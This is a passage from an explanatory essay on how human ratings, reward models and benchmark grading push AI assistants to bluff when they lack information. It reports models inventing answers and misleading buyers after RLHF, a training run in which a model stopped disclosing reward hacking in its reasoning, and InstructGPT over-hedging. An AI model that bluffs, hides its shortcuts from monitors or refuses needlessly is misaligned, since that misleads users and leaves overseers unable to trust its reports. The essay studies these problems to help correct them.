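A second group heard five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, then Marvin was calibrated for the remaining 30. These players chose correctly 76% of the time in the first part and 86% in the second, so they never caught up with the first group. They also relied on doubtful answers more often than people in the earlier part of the study (9% against 3%), although every doubtful answer they saw was wrong. For a third group, Marvin sounded doubtful about five correct answers early on. Those players did worse at first, at 66%, but reached 98% once Marvin was calibrated.

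The game shows that people can make very good use of honest doubt, but the conditions were favorable. Players could look up an answer instantly without losing points, whereas a real user who hears "I'm not sure" has to work to find the answer. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised the scores.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found similar lasting damage to trust. A simulated AI system answered 60 questions based on invented premises and stated its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents, and then learned the result. After the tenth question, one group saw five wrong answers stated with high confidence. That group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of the answers correctly,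 compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. A single confident error had no clear effect, but three lowered the bets.

Correct answers given with low confidence reduced the bets much less than confident errors did, but they lowered earnings almost as much. Participants earned 4.2 cents per question after five such answers, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 when the system had been calibrated throughout. An assistant that often says it can't do things it could do may therefore keep its users' trust but still be much less useful to them.

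No one appears to have repeated the trivia game with current models. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reused its questions, but to compare languages. The closest newer test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In it, people discussed five science and reasoning questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The main experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

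When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an assistant with a good record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the good one 38% of the time and the bad one 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

Jones and colleagues also asked participants to rate the assistants. In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback after every conversation. They rated the assistant that had been wrong in all of the first four conversations 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the one that had been right in all four, and they liked it less. But they rated an assistant that had been wrong in two of the four 3.9, even though they noticed that it made more mistakes. Occasional bluffs may therefore do little harm to an assistant's reputation, even among people who find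 out about them. None of these assistants was designed to admit a limit, so the experiment does not show how much better an honest one would have done.

### Relying on an assistant and liking it

Players in the trivia game used Marvin's doubts well, but the researchers measured their choices and scores, not whether they liked a doubtful answer. How people use an answer can differ from how much they like it. When feedback on the weight estimates cost a lottery ticket, people rated confident and unsure advisers about equally, but they moved their own guesses an average of 77% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 54% of the way towards an unsure one's. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI system's answer. The tool lowered participants' trust in the model without detectably changing how much they relied on it.

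Similarly, the payroll owner might act on an admission by attaching the missing file and still give the response a thumbs-down. So evidence that people act sensibly on honest doubt doesn't show that they will rate it well.

Feedback clearly hurts advisers who were confident and wrong. *RLHS* (2025) likewise found that people became less satisfied with a shopping assistant trained with RLHF once they learned how their decisions had turned out. But these results don't show that feedback would raise ratings for admissions, because none of the experiments asked people to rate an "I can't answer that" again after learning that the confident alternative was false. It is therefore still unclear how much of the large penalty that Nahar and colleagues found would remain after such feedback.

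### When honesty improves a reputation

In these experiments, advisers benefited from expressing honest doubt when people saw the errors, remembered them and knew which adviser had made them. In ordinary chats, people often don't see the errors. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

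Chat logs show users doing some checking, but not much. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7%, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. But asking the same assistant "Are you sure?" may not expose an error, and only 1.3% of the assistants' replies contained a written web address. The logs don't record any checking done elsewhere.

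Biswas and Lin found that the odds of users disputing a reply rather than carrying on were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies. They did not separate inability from policy, and many of those users may simply have been annoyed. But this resembles the weight-guessing experiment, where people checked the unsure adviser more often than the confident one. Some ways of showing doubt can instead discourage outside checks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people clicked fewer links and searched the web less when they saw uncertainty marked on the individual relationships within an answer.

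Even when users discover an error, they may not hold it against the assistant later. In the experiments, people learned of an error within minutes and then dealt with the same adviser again. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that real users may return only when they next need something, and that the gap could weaken any distrust. People who vote between two anonymous models can't penalize either one for an earlier bluff, because they don't know which models they are judging.

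Users also have to connect a bad outcome with the assistant. Jones and colleagues note that the results of financial or career advice may arrive late and depend on many other things. A rejected job applicant, for example, can rarely tell whether the assistant's advice caused the rejection.

Even when users do blame the assistant for an error, they may penalize a different reply. In the betting game, confident errors on mathematics questions also lowered people's bets on trivia questions, and vice versa. The payroll owner who discovers the invented total might give a low rating to the assistant's next reply, which could be an honest admission that it cannot do something.

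All three conditions are most likely to hold when an error shows up quickly and has an obvious source, such as when code the assistant just wrote fails to run. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the replies in 14% of longer conversations about technical help and in about 5% of those about writing. At least one condition is probably missing in much of ordinary chat.

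## How low ratings for admissions can train a model to bluff

Preference data can therefore contain votes for bluffs that the voters would later regret. Simple mathematics shows how training a model on those votes can amplify a modest preference for bluffs, and researchers have measured parts of this process in real models.

### From votes to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each reply a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

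P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. If a share p of raters prefer A, the formula gives a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)) between the scores, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose 100 raters compare an invented payroll total with an admission that no spreadsheet arrived, and 70 of them choose the total. The gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in favor of the bluff. If 90 out of 100 choose a correct total over an admission, that gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The 90% is only an illustration, but the 70% matches the first experiment by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues.

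A reward model learns these gaps gradually. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual training rule. For each pair of replies, the reward model's error is −ln of the probability that the formula gives to the reply the rater chose, and training minimizes the average error. Each vote for the bluff raises the gap, and each vote for the admission lowers it. If the bluff gets 70 votes and the admission gets 30, these effects balance when the formula predicts a 70% win rate for the bluff, which means a gap of 0.85.

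### When guessing pays

Only differences between scores matter, so the admission's reward can be set to zero. A wrong answer then earns 0.85 and a correct one earns 2.20. If an assistant has a chance p of guessing correctly, its expected reward for guessing is:

2.20p + 0.85(1 − p)

A guess with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 1.52. Even a guess with no chance of being right gets 0.85, which is more than the admission gets. Training on these rewards would therefore discourage admissions at every level of confidence. It would still encourage accuracy, because correct answers get higher rewards than wrong ones. A developer who tracked only the number of correct answers could see steady improvement while the model stopped admitting what it couldn't do.

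Now suppose the developer gives raters the time and files they need to check each total, and the share who prefer the wrong total to the admission falls from 70% to 20%. A wrong answer now scores ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so guessing scores better on average than admitting only if the model's chance of being right is above about 39%. The table shows the result for other shares, still assuming that 90% of raters prefer a correct answer to an admission.

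| Raters who prefer a wrong answer to an admission | Reward for a wrong answer | Guessing pays when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | anything, even zero |
| 50% | 0 | above zero |
| 40% | −0.41 | above 16% |
| 30% | −0.85 | above 28% |
| 20% | −1.39 | above 39% |
| 10% | −2.20 | above 50% |
| 5% | −2.94 | above 57% |

Even if only one rater in twenty were fooled by wrong answers, a model with a 60% chance of being right would win more votes by guessing than by admitting it didn't know. Those odds may be fine for a pub quiz but far too low for a drug dose. Votes record which reply people preferred, but not how much harm a wrong one could do.

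A strong preference for correct answers also encourages guessing. If 99% of raters chose a correct answer over an admission, which would be reasonable, the threshold in the 20% row would fall from 39% to 23%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) derives a similar threshold for the same trade-off when a program does the grading.

All of these thresholds assume that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that it can't, and that half of the confident answers in its training data were correct. Raters who check carefully would choose a confident answer over an admission 90% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which averages 55%. The reward model would then score every confident answer 0.20 above an admission, so the assistant would again score higher by guessing at every level of confidence, despite the raters' careful checking. If fewer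 than about 43% of the confident answers had been correct, the reward model would instead score admissions higher on every question, including those the assistant could answer, so in neither case would the assistant learn when to guess.

Real reward models fall between these extremes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public ones in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent models that ranked at or near the top of a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older model from the OpenAssistant project. On school mathematics problems, the older model did no better than chance at scoring correct solutions above incorrect ones of similar length.

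The recent models were more accurate, but a wrong hint from the user could skew their scores. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model had given the correct answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The five reward models then favored the suggested answer between 24% and 63% of the time. If the payroll owner wrote "I think it was about $48,000", the remark might raise the score of an invented total close to that figure.

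A missing file should be easier for the reward model to handle than a factual question. The model receives the owner's message as well as the reply, so it could learn that no total can be trusted when there is no spreadsheet. Learning this depends on whether the raters noticed that the spreadsheet was missing.

### How training magnifies a preference

Developers don't usually let a model pursue reward without limit, because it would drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Instead, they charge the model for moving away from its starting point. Training aims to maximize:

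average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the starting model, and β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. For any given rewards, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β). This multiplies the odds of a bluff rather than an admission by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the bluff's reward minus the admission's.

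With a gap of 0.85, the odds of bluffing rise 5.4-fold when β is 0.5 and about 4,800-fold when β is 0.1. If the starting model bluffs in 10% of cases where a file is missing and admits the problem in the rest, the trained model would bluff in 38% of such cases when β is 0.5 and 99.8% when β is 0.1, even though three in ten raters preferred the admission.

Raters preferred the bluff by 7 to 3. If β were 1, training would multiply the model's odds of bluffing by that ratio, about 2.3. A β of 0.5 would square the multiplier, and a β of 0.1 would raise it to the tenth power. A clear but far from unanimous preference among raters can therefore train the model to bluff almost every time.

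Small penalties grow in the same way. In the older preference data discussed earlier, texts with words of doubt won about 47% of their comparisons, a gap of only 0.12. At a β of 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of leaving out the doubt by 3.3.

These figures apply to training that runs to completion. In practice, developers stop earlier, and they often rescale rewards, so a β of 0.1 in one project may not mean the same as 0.1 in another. They also combine ratings with other rewards, some of which may favor honesty.

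This training step also works only on replies that the model writes. If a model invents a total every time a spreadsheet is missing, the reward model has no admissions to score. Even if raters preferred admissions, the developer would have to supply examples of them before this step could make them more common.

### Do reward models penalize doubt?

In an early test, *Relying on the Unreliable* used the OpenAssistant reward model to score different ways of starting a reply to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" The model was trained on the four public datasets described earlier. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82, and doubtful ones −1.86.

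By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 between the reward model's scores for plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would prefer the plain one about 99.7% of the time. *Relying on the Unreliable* also reports that the people whose choices trained the model had a much weaker preference, choosing hedged texts only about 9% less often than plain ones in direct comparisons. The reward model may have exaggerated a mild human bias. But it had learned from complete replies, and the test used fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so these scores may not be a good guide to how it would score a finished answer.

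In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the same OpenAssistant model, on complete answers. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. They argue that a good reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest. All five models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones.

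The reward models also became less accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, by 22.6% on average, when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. They gave plain wording a higher score whether or not they had ranked the answers correctly in the first place. A penalty that ignores whether the doubt is justified teaches an assistant to drop its hedges everywhere, including where they would have warned the user.

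Reward models also tend to favor replies that state high numerical confidence. Leng and colleagues took replies from a standard test set and added a line giving the assistant's confidence as either 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 out of 10. When two copies of a reply differed only in this number, the reward models usually scored the confident copy higher, even if people had originally rejected the reply. When the rejected reply had a high number and the preferred reply had a low one, the reward models picked the rejected reply much more often.

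Fein and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026, using the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. They checked whether each reward model gave its highest score to "high" confidence more often when it had identified the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the OpenAssistant model (1 would be a perfect match). Newer reward models therefore match confidence to correctness somewhat better, but not well enough to be relied on for this.

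In each of these tests, the reply still contained an answer or the start of one. Testing the payroll example would instead mean comparing "No spreadsheet came with your message" with "The March payroll came to $48,210." Zheng and colleagues scored refusals with reward models, but those refusals concerned safety. A test of admitted inability would be easy to run on public reward models, because it needs only prompts with something missing and two replies to each. Until someone publishes one, the evidence that reward models penalize these admissions comes mainly from the votes they learn from and from how they score milder expressions of doubt.

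### What happens to models trained on ratings

A biased reward model does harm only if the assistant picks up the bias. Early evidence that this happens came from comparing models before and after RLHF. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared three versions of GPT-3: one with no further training, one trained on example replies, and one trained with RLHF. When prompted to express their confidence, the first two used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF version used more phrases of certainty. Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal. But OpenAI and Meta had not designed these versions as an experiment, so other changes in training may have contributed.

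Leng and colleagues did more to isolate the cause by training their own models. They took versions of Llama 3 and Mistral that had been fine-tuned only on example replies and applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual procedure for the final step of RLHF. After PPO, the models generally answered more questions correctly, but their stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

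The reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can't have directly caused this result. The prompts in this ordinary version of the training did not ask the models to state their confidence, so there were few if any scores to reward. Perhaps the training rewarded a confident tone in ordinary replies, and this carried over when the researchers later asked for a number.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people only a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to reading comprehension and programming problems. People were more likely to accept the model's answers after RLHF, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. On the reading questions, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective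 or invented evidence.

This result supports the worry that RLHF can teach a model to seem right. But the model had to answer every question, so the study did not test whether raters would have preferred an answer to an admission. The study also suggests that a few minutes of checking may not be enough, since the training can make errors harder to find. In the calculation above, the share of raters who fall for a wrong answer stayed fixed, but it can rise again if training makes wrong answers more persuasive.

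#### A model that stopped saying "unknown"

The closest test of the whole chain is a more recent study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which placed an assistant in a simulated online shop. A buyer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices. The assistant sees a table of features. The researchers varied whether the table showed that the product had the feature the buyer wanted, showed that it lacked it, or gave no information about it. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that aimed to satisfy the buyer.

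When the table gave no information, the model's statements changed as follows.

| What the assistant told the buyer | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It is unknown whether it does | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks the feature | 16.8% | 5.8% |

Before training, the assistant admitted the gap in its information about three times as often as it made a favorable claim. Afterwards, it made the claim almost nine times as often as it admitted the gap. The odds of bluffing rather than admitting the gap rose about 26-fold, the kind of change the KL formula predicts from a moderate preference and a moderate β. Evaluators were also more satisfied, giving the top mark to more than 80% of the trained model's replies.

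Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability it gave each option. After RLHF, its claims to buyers depended much less on those beliefs. The researchers concluded that the training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, not just more confused about the facts.

Training also increased false claims when the table showed that the product lacked the feature, from 11.8% to 67.9% of replies. It evidently discouraged bad news of any kind, and it may have discouraged "I don't know" partly because that answer disappoints the buyer. The odds of a false claim rose somewhat more when the facts were unknown (about 21-fold) than when the feature was absent (about 16-fold).

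Some of the bluffs became harder to catch. The researchers measured "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, such as advertising a fund's strong past returns but leaving out the risks. They estimated that before RLHF, paltering and unsupported claims harmed buyers' decisions by similar amounts. After RLHF, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. An assistant with no payroll file could likewise avoid admitting it lacks the file without inventing a number, for example by describing at length how to find a payroll total, and a rater who checked only for false statements would find nothing wrong.

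Several features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers focused on the cheapest product in each set, where a favorable claim would please the buyer most. The training mainly rewarded immediate satisfaction, and the model was small and is now old. A commercial developer would normally mix in other rewards and test for false claims before release. Still, the experiment shows that training for satisfaction can make a model bluff, including about gaps it previously admitted.

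### When raters reward doubt instead

DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF because raters penalize expressions of uncertainty. In one of DeVilling's examples, a user asks a model with no clock for the time in Tokyo, and the model replies with an exact time. When the user questions this, the model admits that it has no access to live data.

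An early result from OpenAI contradicts the general claim. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that InstructGPT, the company's first well-known model trained with RLHF, sometimes hedged too much. Asked a simple question, it might say that there was no single answer and list several possibilities, even when one was fairly clearly right. They suspected that this was partly because they had told their raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, so the raters tended to favor hedged replies and the reward model learned that preference.

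This explanation is a suspicion, since Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model under different instructions. But it fits the mathematics, because RLHF amplifies whatever raters reward, whether that is bluffing or needless caution. If 70% of raters prefer an admission to a correct answer, the same 0.85 gap pushes the model to hold back answers it knows.

DeVilling's own proposals include training raters to penalize unjustified claims and collecting data that reward appropriate doubt. These could work only if the problem lies in what raters reward, not in RLHF itself.

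Ratings are not the only cause of bluffing. Before any RLHF, the assistant in the simulated shop already claimed an unknown feature in about a fifth of cases. Models first learn from text in which people mostly write down what they know, so they may be more inclined to supply an answer than to decline. Automatic grading can also reward guesses. Someone who sees a released model bluff usually can't tell which of these was the cause.

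Recent models still give little warning when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones.

Some questions in *Wrong with Confidence* left out a detail the model needed to understand what the user meant. Models sometimes asked for it. When they answered anyway, they pointed out the missing detail or stated their assumption in only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%). About half of these answers were wrong. This resembles the payroll case, but the figures don't show whether ratings caused the behavior.

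Other results show that models don't necessarily bluff when their developers use human preferences. Anthropic has crowd workers choose between replies, yet Claude Mythos Preview rarely invented missing context. Outsiders don't know how much of this came from better ratings and how much from separate training against invented answers.

### When training penalizes disclosure

A penalty for honesty can come not only from users but also from training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before giving a final reply, and it may reveal that the model is taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures on what can happen under such training. The figures come from a small training run that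 was not part of any production model, so they do not describe how Gemini 4 Argon behaves.

According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had largely given up shortcuts. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide to the total number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

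Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the reward, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although two runs can differ by chance.

This run shows what training can do when it penalizes disclosing a problem. No user rated anything, so the run doesn't measure how people respond to admissions. The model could have avoided the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and it moved towards not mentioning them. An assistant that never received a payroll spreadsheet can't fix the underlying problem, because it can't make the file appear. If raters mark down "No spreadsheet came with your message", it can get a better rating only by writing something else.

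## How automatic grading rewards guessing, and scoring rules that can stop it

A model could also learn to bluff without anyone rating its replies. Developers test models on large sets of questions with known answers, and most of these tests give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use the scores to help decide how to train a model and which version to release. A released model that bluffs may therefore not have learned to do so from users' votes.

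### Why every guess is worth trying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer, a blank and an "I don't know" all earn 0. If a student has a chance p of being right, the average score for guessing is:

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

When a blank and a wrong answer both earn 0, a guess scores better on average than a blank if it has any chance of being right, even one in a thousand. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

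Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing, and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model answers "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 60%. The second guesses, and on average scores 64% and gives 360 false answers. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place the second model higher.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

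The 2025 paper also checked how ten influential tests treat abstention. Nine gave it no credit. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies from 1 to 10, and under the scoring guide "I don't know" could rank below a fair reply with invented facts. Several of the other tests also use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the correct one. Such a grader sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which rewards guessing even more.

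Test-style scores can enter training directly through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers a question, a program checks the answer and scores it 1 or 0, and training makes the replies that scored 1 more likely. Scores also affect training indirectly, because developers tend to keep the data and methods that raise them.

In the earlier example with raters, a wrong total scored higher than an admission. Here both score zero, and guessing helps only because some guesses are right. The proof by Kalai and colleagues therefore assumes that every question has a correct answer the model could give. In the payroll request, the model can't find the correct total because the spreadsheet is missing. A program would almost always give 0 to an invented total and 0 to the admission, so training on that request alone would barely favor either. Automatic grading can explain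 bluffs about missing files only if models learn a habit of answering from questions that have answers and then apply it to requests that don't.

Models also have some tendency to invent facts before any grading starts. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that when facts have no pattern behind them, as with birthdays, the share the resulting model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of them, because it has learned what birthdays look like but has no way to work out a particular person's. The paper doesn't treat these errors as inevitable in a finished assistant, since a simple program could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

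### What reasoning training does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out a necessary detail. For example, one user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't give the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. For three of the datasets, the researchers took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, much as a user might forget to attach a spreadsheet.

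Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but generally made them abstain less on unanswerable ones. This is what one would expect if a habit of answering carried over from the first kind of question to the second.

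However, both of these models learned to reason mainly by imitating text that other models had written, so they may have copied the habit from that text rather than learned it from 1-or-0 rewards. Tülu 3, a series of open models, offers a better comparison because its developers released a copy from each stage of training. The stages used example replies, then preference data, then RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the RLVR stage reduced abstention.

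The finished Tülu model still abstained more reliably overall than the untrained version, so the first two stages together must have increased abstention by more than RLVR reduced it. But the finished model did no better on questions with missing context, the kind closest to the payroll request. The evidence comes from one old series of models and an automatic judge that agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, but it still links a drop in abstention to automatic grading more directly than a comparison of finished products can.

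### AI judges also mark down admissions

Developers often use another language model to judge replies to open-ended requests, such as cover letters, because a program can't check them the way it checks a sum. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B choose the winners again in the 49,938 Arena contests described earlier. The table shows how much each kind of refusal lowered the chance of winning, after adjusting for reply length and other factors.

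| Judge | Technical refusal | Ethical refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | 20 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o | 20 points | 12 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 29 points | 23 points |

Pasch concludes that AI judges are more lenient than people towards ethical refusals but not technical ones. For technical refusals, GPT-4o matched the human voters and Llama was harsher. Replacing human raters with GPT-4o would therefore have kept the penalty for admitting a limit, and using Llama would have increased it.

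Neither judge had a correct answer to compare the replies with, so they could miss an invented gold price as easily as a human voter could. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually preferred an admission when it played the part of their participants, but those participants knew that the other reply was false. An AI judge may treat admissions fairly only when it can tell that the other reply is false. The judges may also have learned their preferences from human ratings during training, so AI judging is not entirely independent of what users prefer.

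AI judges can penalize expressions of doubt even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and a reply, and asked them only whether the reply was correct. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of correct replies in their plain form, but only 47.8% after the researchers added phrases of doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%.

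The small judge also rejected more of the wrong answers when they were hedged (87.2%) than when they were plain (46.8%), apparently because it treated doubt itself as an error. Some of the added phrases may have misled it, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which sounds like the start of an abstention. Human judges in the same study graded answers by whether they were correct. People's dislike of hedges may therefore matter less when they check an answer against a reference than when they choose the reply they prefer.

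The same paper tested whether doubt could change which of two models won. Adding phrases of doubt to the stronger model's replies switched more than 30% of the judges' preferences to the weaker model. All of these judges are now outdated, and larger models were generally less affected. But the result for the 8B model still matters because developers often use small, cheap models for large grading jobs.

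### What bluffs in released models say about their cause

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the abbreviation.

Any of the causes discussed so far could have produced these answers. A model that has learned to imitate text can write something that looks like the expansion of an abbreviation, it earns no points on an exam for leaving the question blank, and a rater who doesn't know the abbreviation might well believe the answer.

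OpenAI's test with missing images is more informative. The older model, o3, confidently described the missing images in most cases, while GPT-5 rarely did. No answer to such a question can be right, so a 1-or-0 test would not have rewarded o3's replies directly. o3 must have carried over a habit from other questions, which could have come from tests, ratings or both. The large improvement shows that a developer can remove most of this kind of bluffing, but OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the test doesn't show which change worked.

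Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 suggest that bluffing has more than one cause. The new model made up missing inputs less often than its predecessors but attempted factual questions more readily. If user ratings had simply taught it to avoid admitting its limits, both kinds of bluffing should have become more common. More likely, Anthropic trained the model not to make up inputs, while something else, possibly accuracy scores, encouraged it to attempt more factual questions. Anthropic's published figures are not enough to confirm this.

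The wording or format of a request can matter as much as training in whether a model admits it has no answer. In Usman's experiment, GPT-5.5 almost always admitted that it had no data when it could answer in free text, but invented an answer every time a form required one. Its training was the same in both cases, so neither ratings nor grading alone can explain the difference.

To separate the effects of human ratings and 1-or-0 grading, a developer would need to train one copy of a model on each alone and a third on both, then give all three the same requests that refer to missing files. Tülu 3's training stages come closest to this, but each stage built on the last, so their effects are hard to separate completely.

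### Making wrong answers cost something

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some human exams do. Kalai and colleagues mention India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect this score from answering:

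p − L(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Moving the penalty to the other side gives p > L(1 − p), or p(1 + L) > L. The model should therefore answer only when:

p > L / (1 + L)

The threshold is 1/2 with a penalty of 1, 3/4 with a penalty of 3, and 9/10 with a penalty of 9. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but this is an error, since its formula gives 3. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

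| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only above | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and "I don't know" scores 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

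When the payroll file is missing, the model has almost no chance of guessing the right total, so even a tiny penalty for wrong answers makes admitting the problem the better reply. The size of the penalty matters more for questions the model can partly answer. No single penalty suits all of these questions, because a wrong guess about an abbreviation does less harm than a wrong guess about how much weight an elevator can carry.

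Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty for errors in the question itself, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. They want developers to add such rules to the tests that already dominate leaderboards. They argue that a few extra tests for invented facts would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

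Real users almost never state a penalty, as the 2026 paper acknowledges. The owner of the payroll spreadsheet, for example, does not say that a wrong total would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would do good. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly needs a sensible default for users who don't state one. The three-way scoring also has no obvious place for a hedged answer or a reply that asks for the missing file.

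### Telling a model about the penalty

Current models respond too little to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. The instructions allowed the models to abstain, set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and asked the models to maximize their score. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

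If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 100 and declining to answer scores 0, answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 99% confident. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, worse than the 0 it would score by never answering.

In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues found that four models were more flexible on SimpleQA, abstaining more often as the stated threshold rose from 0 to 90%. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised every model's average score; GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still answered so often that their average scores were below zero.

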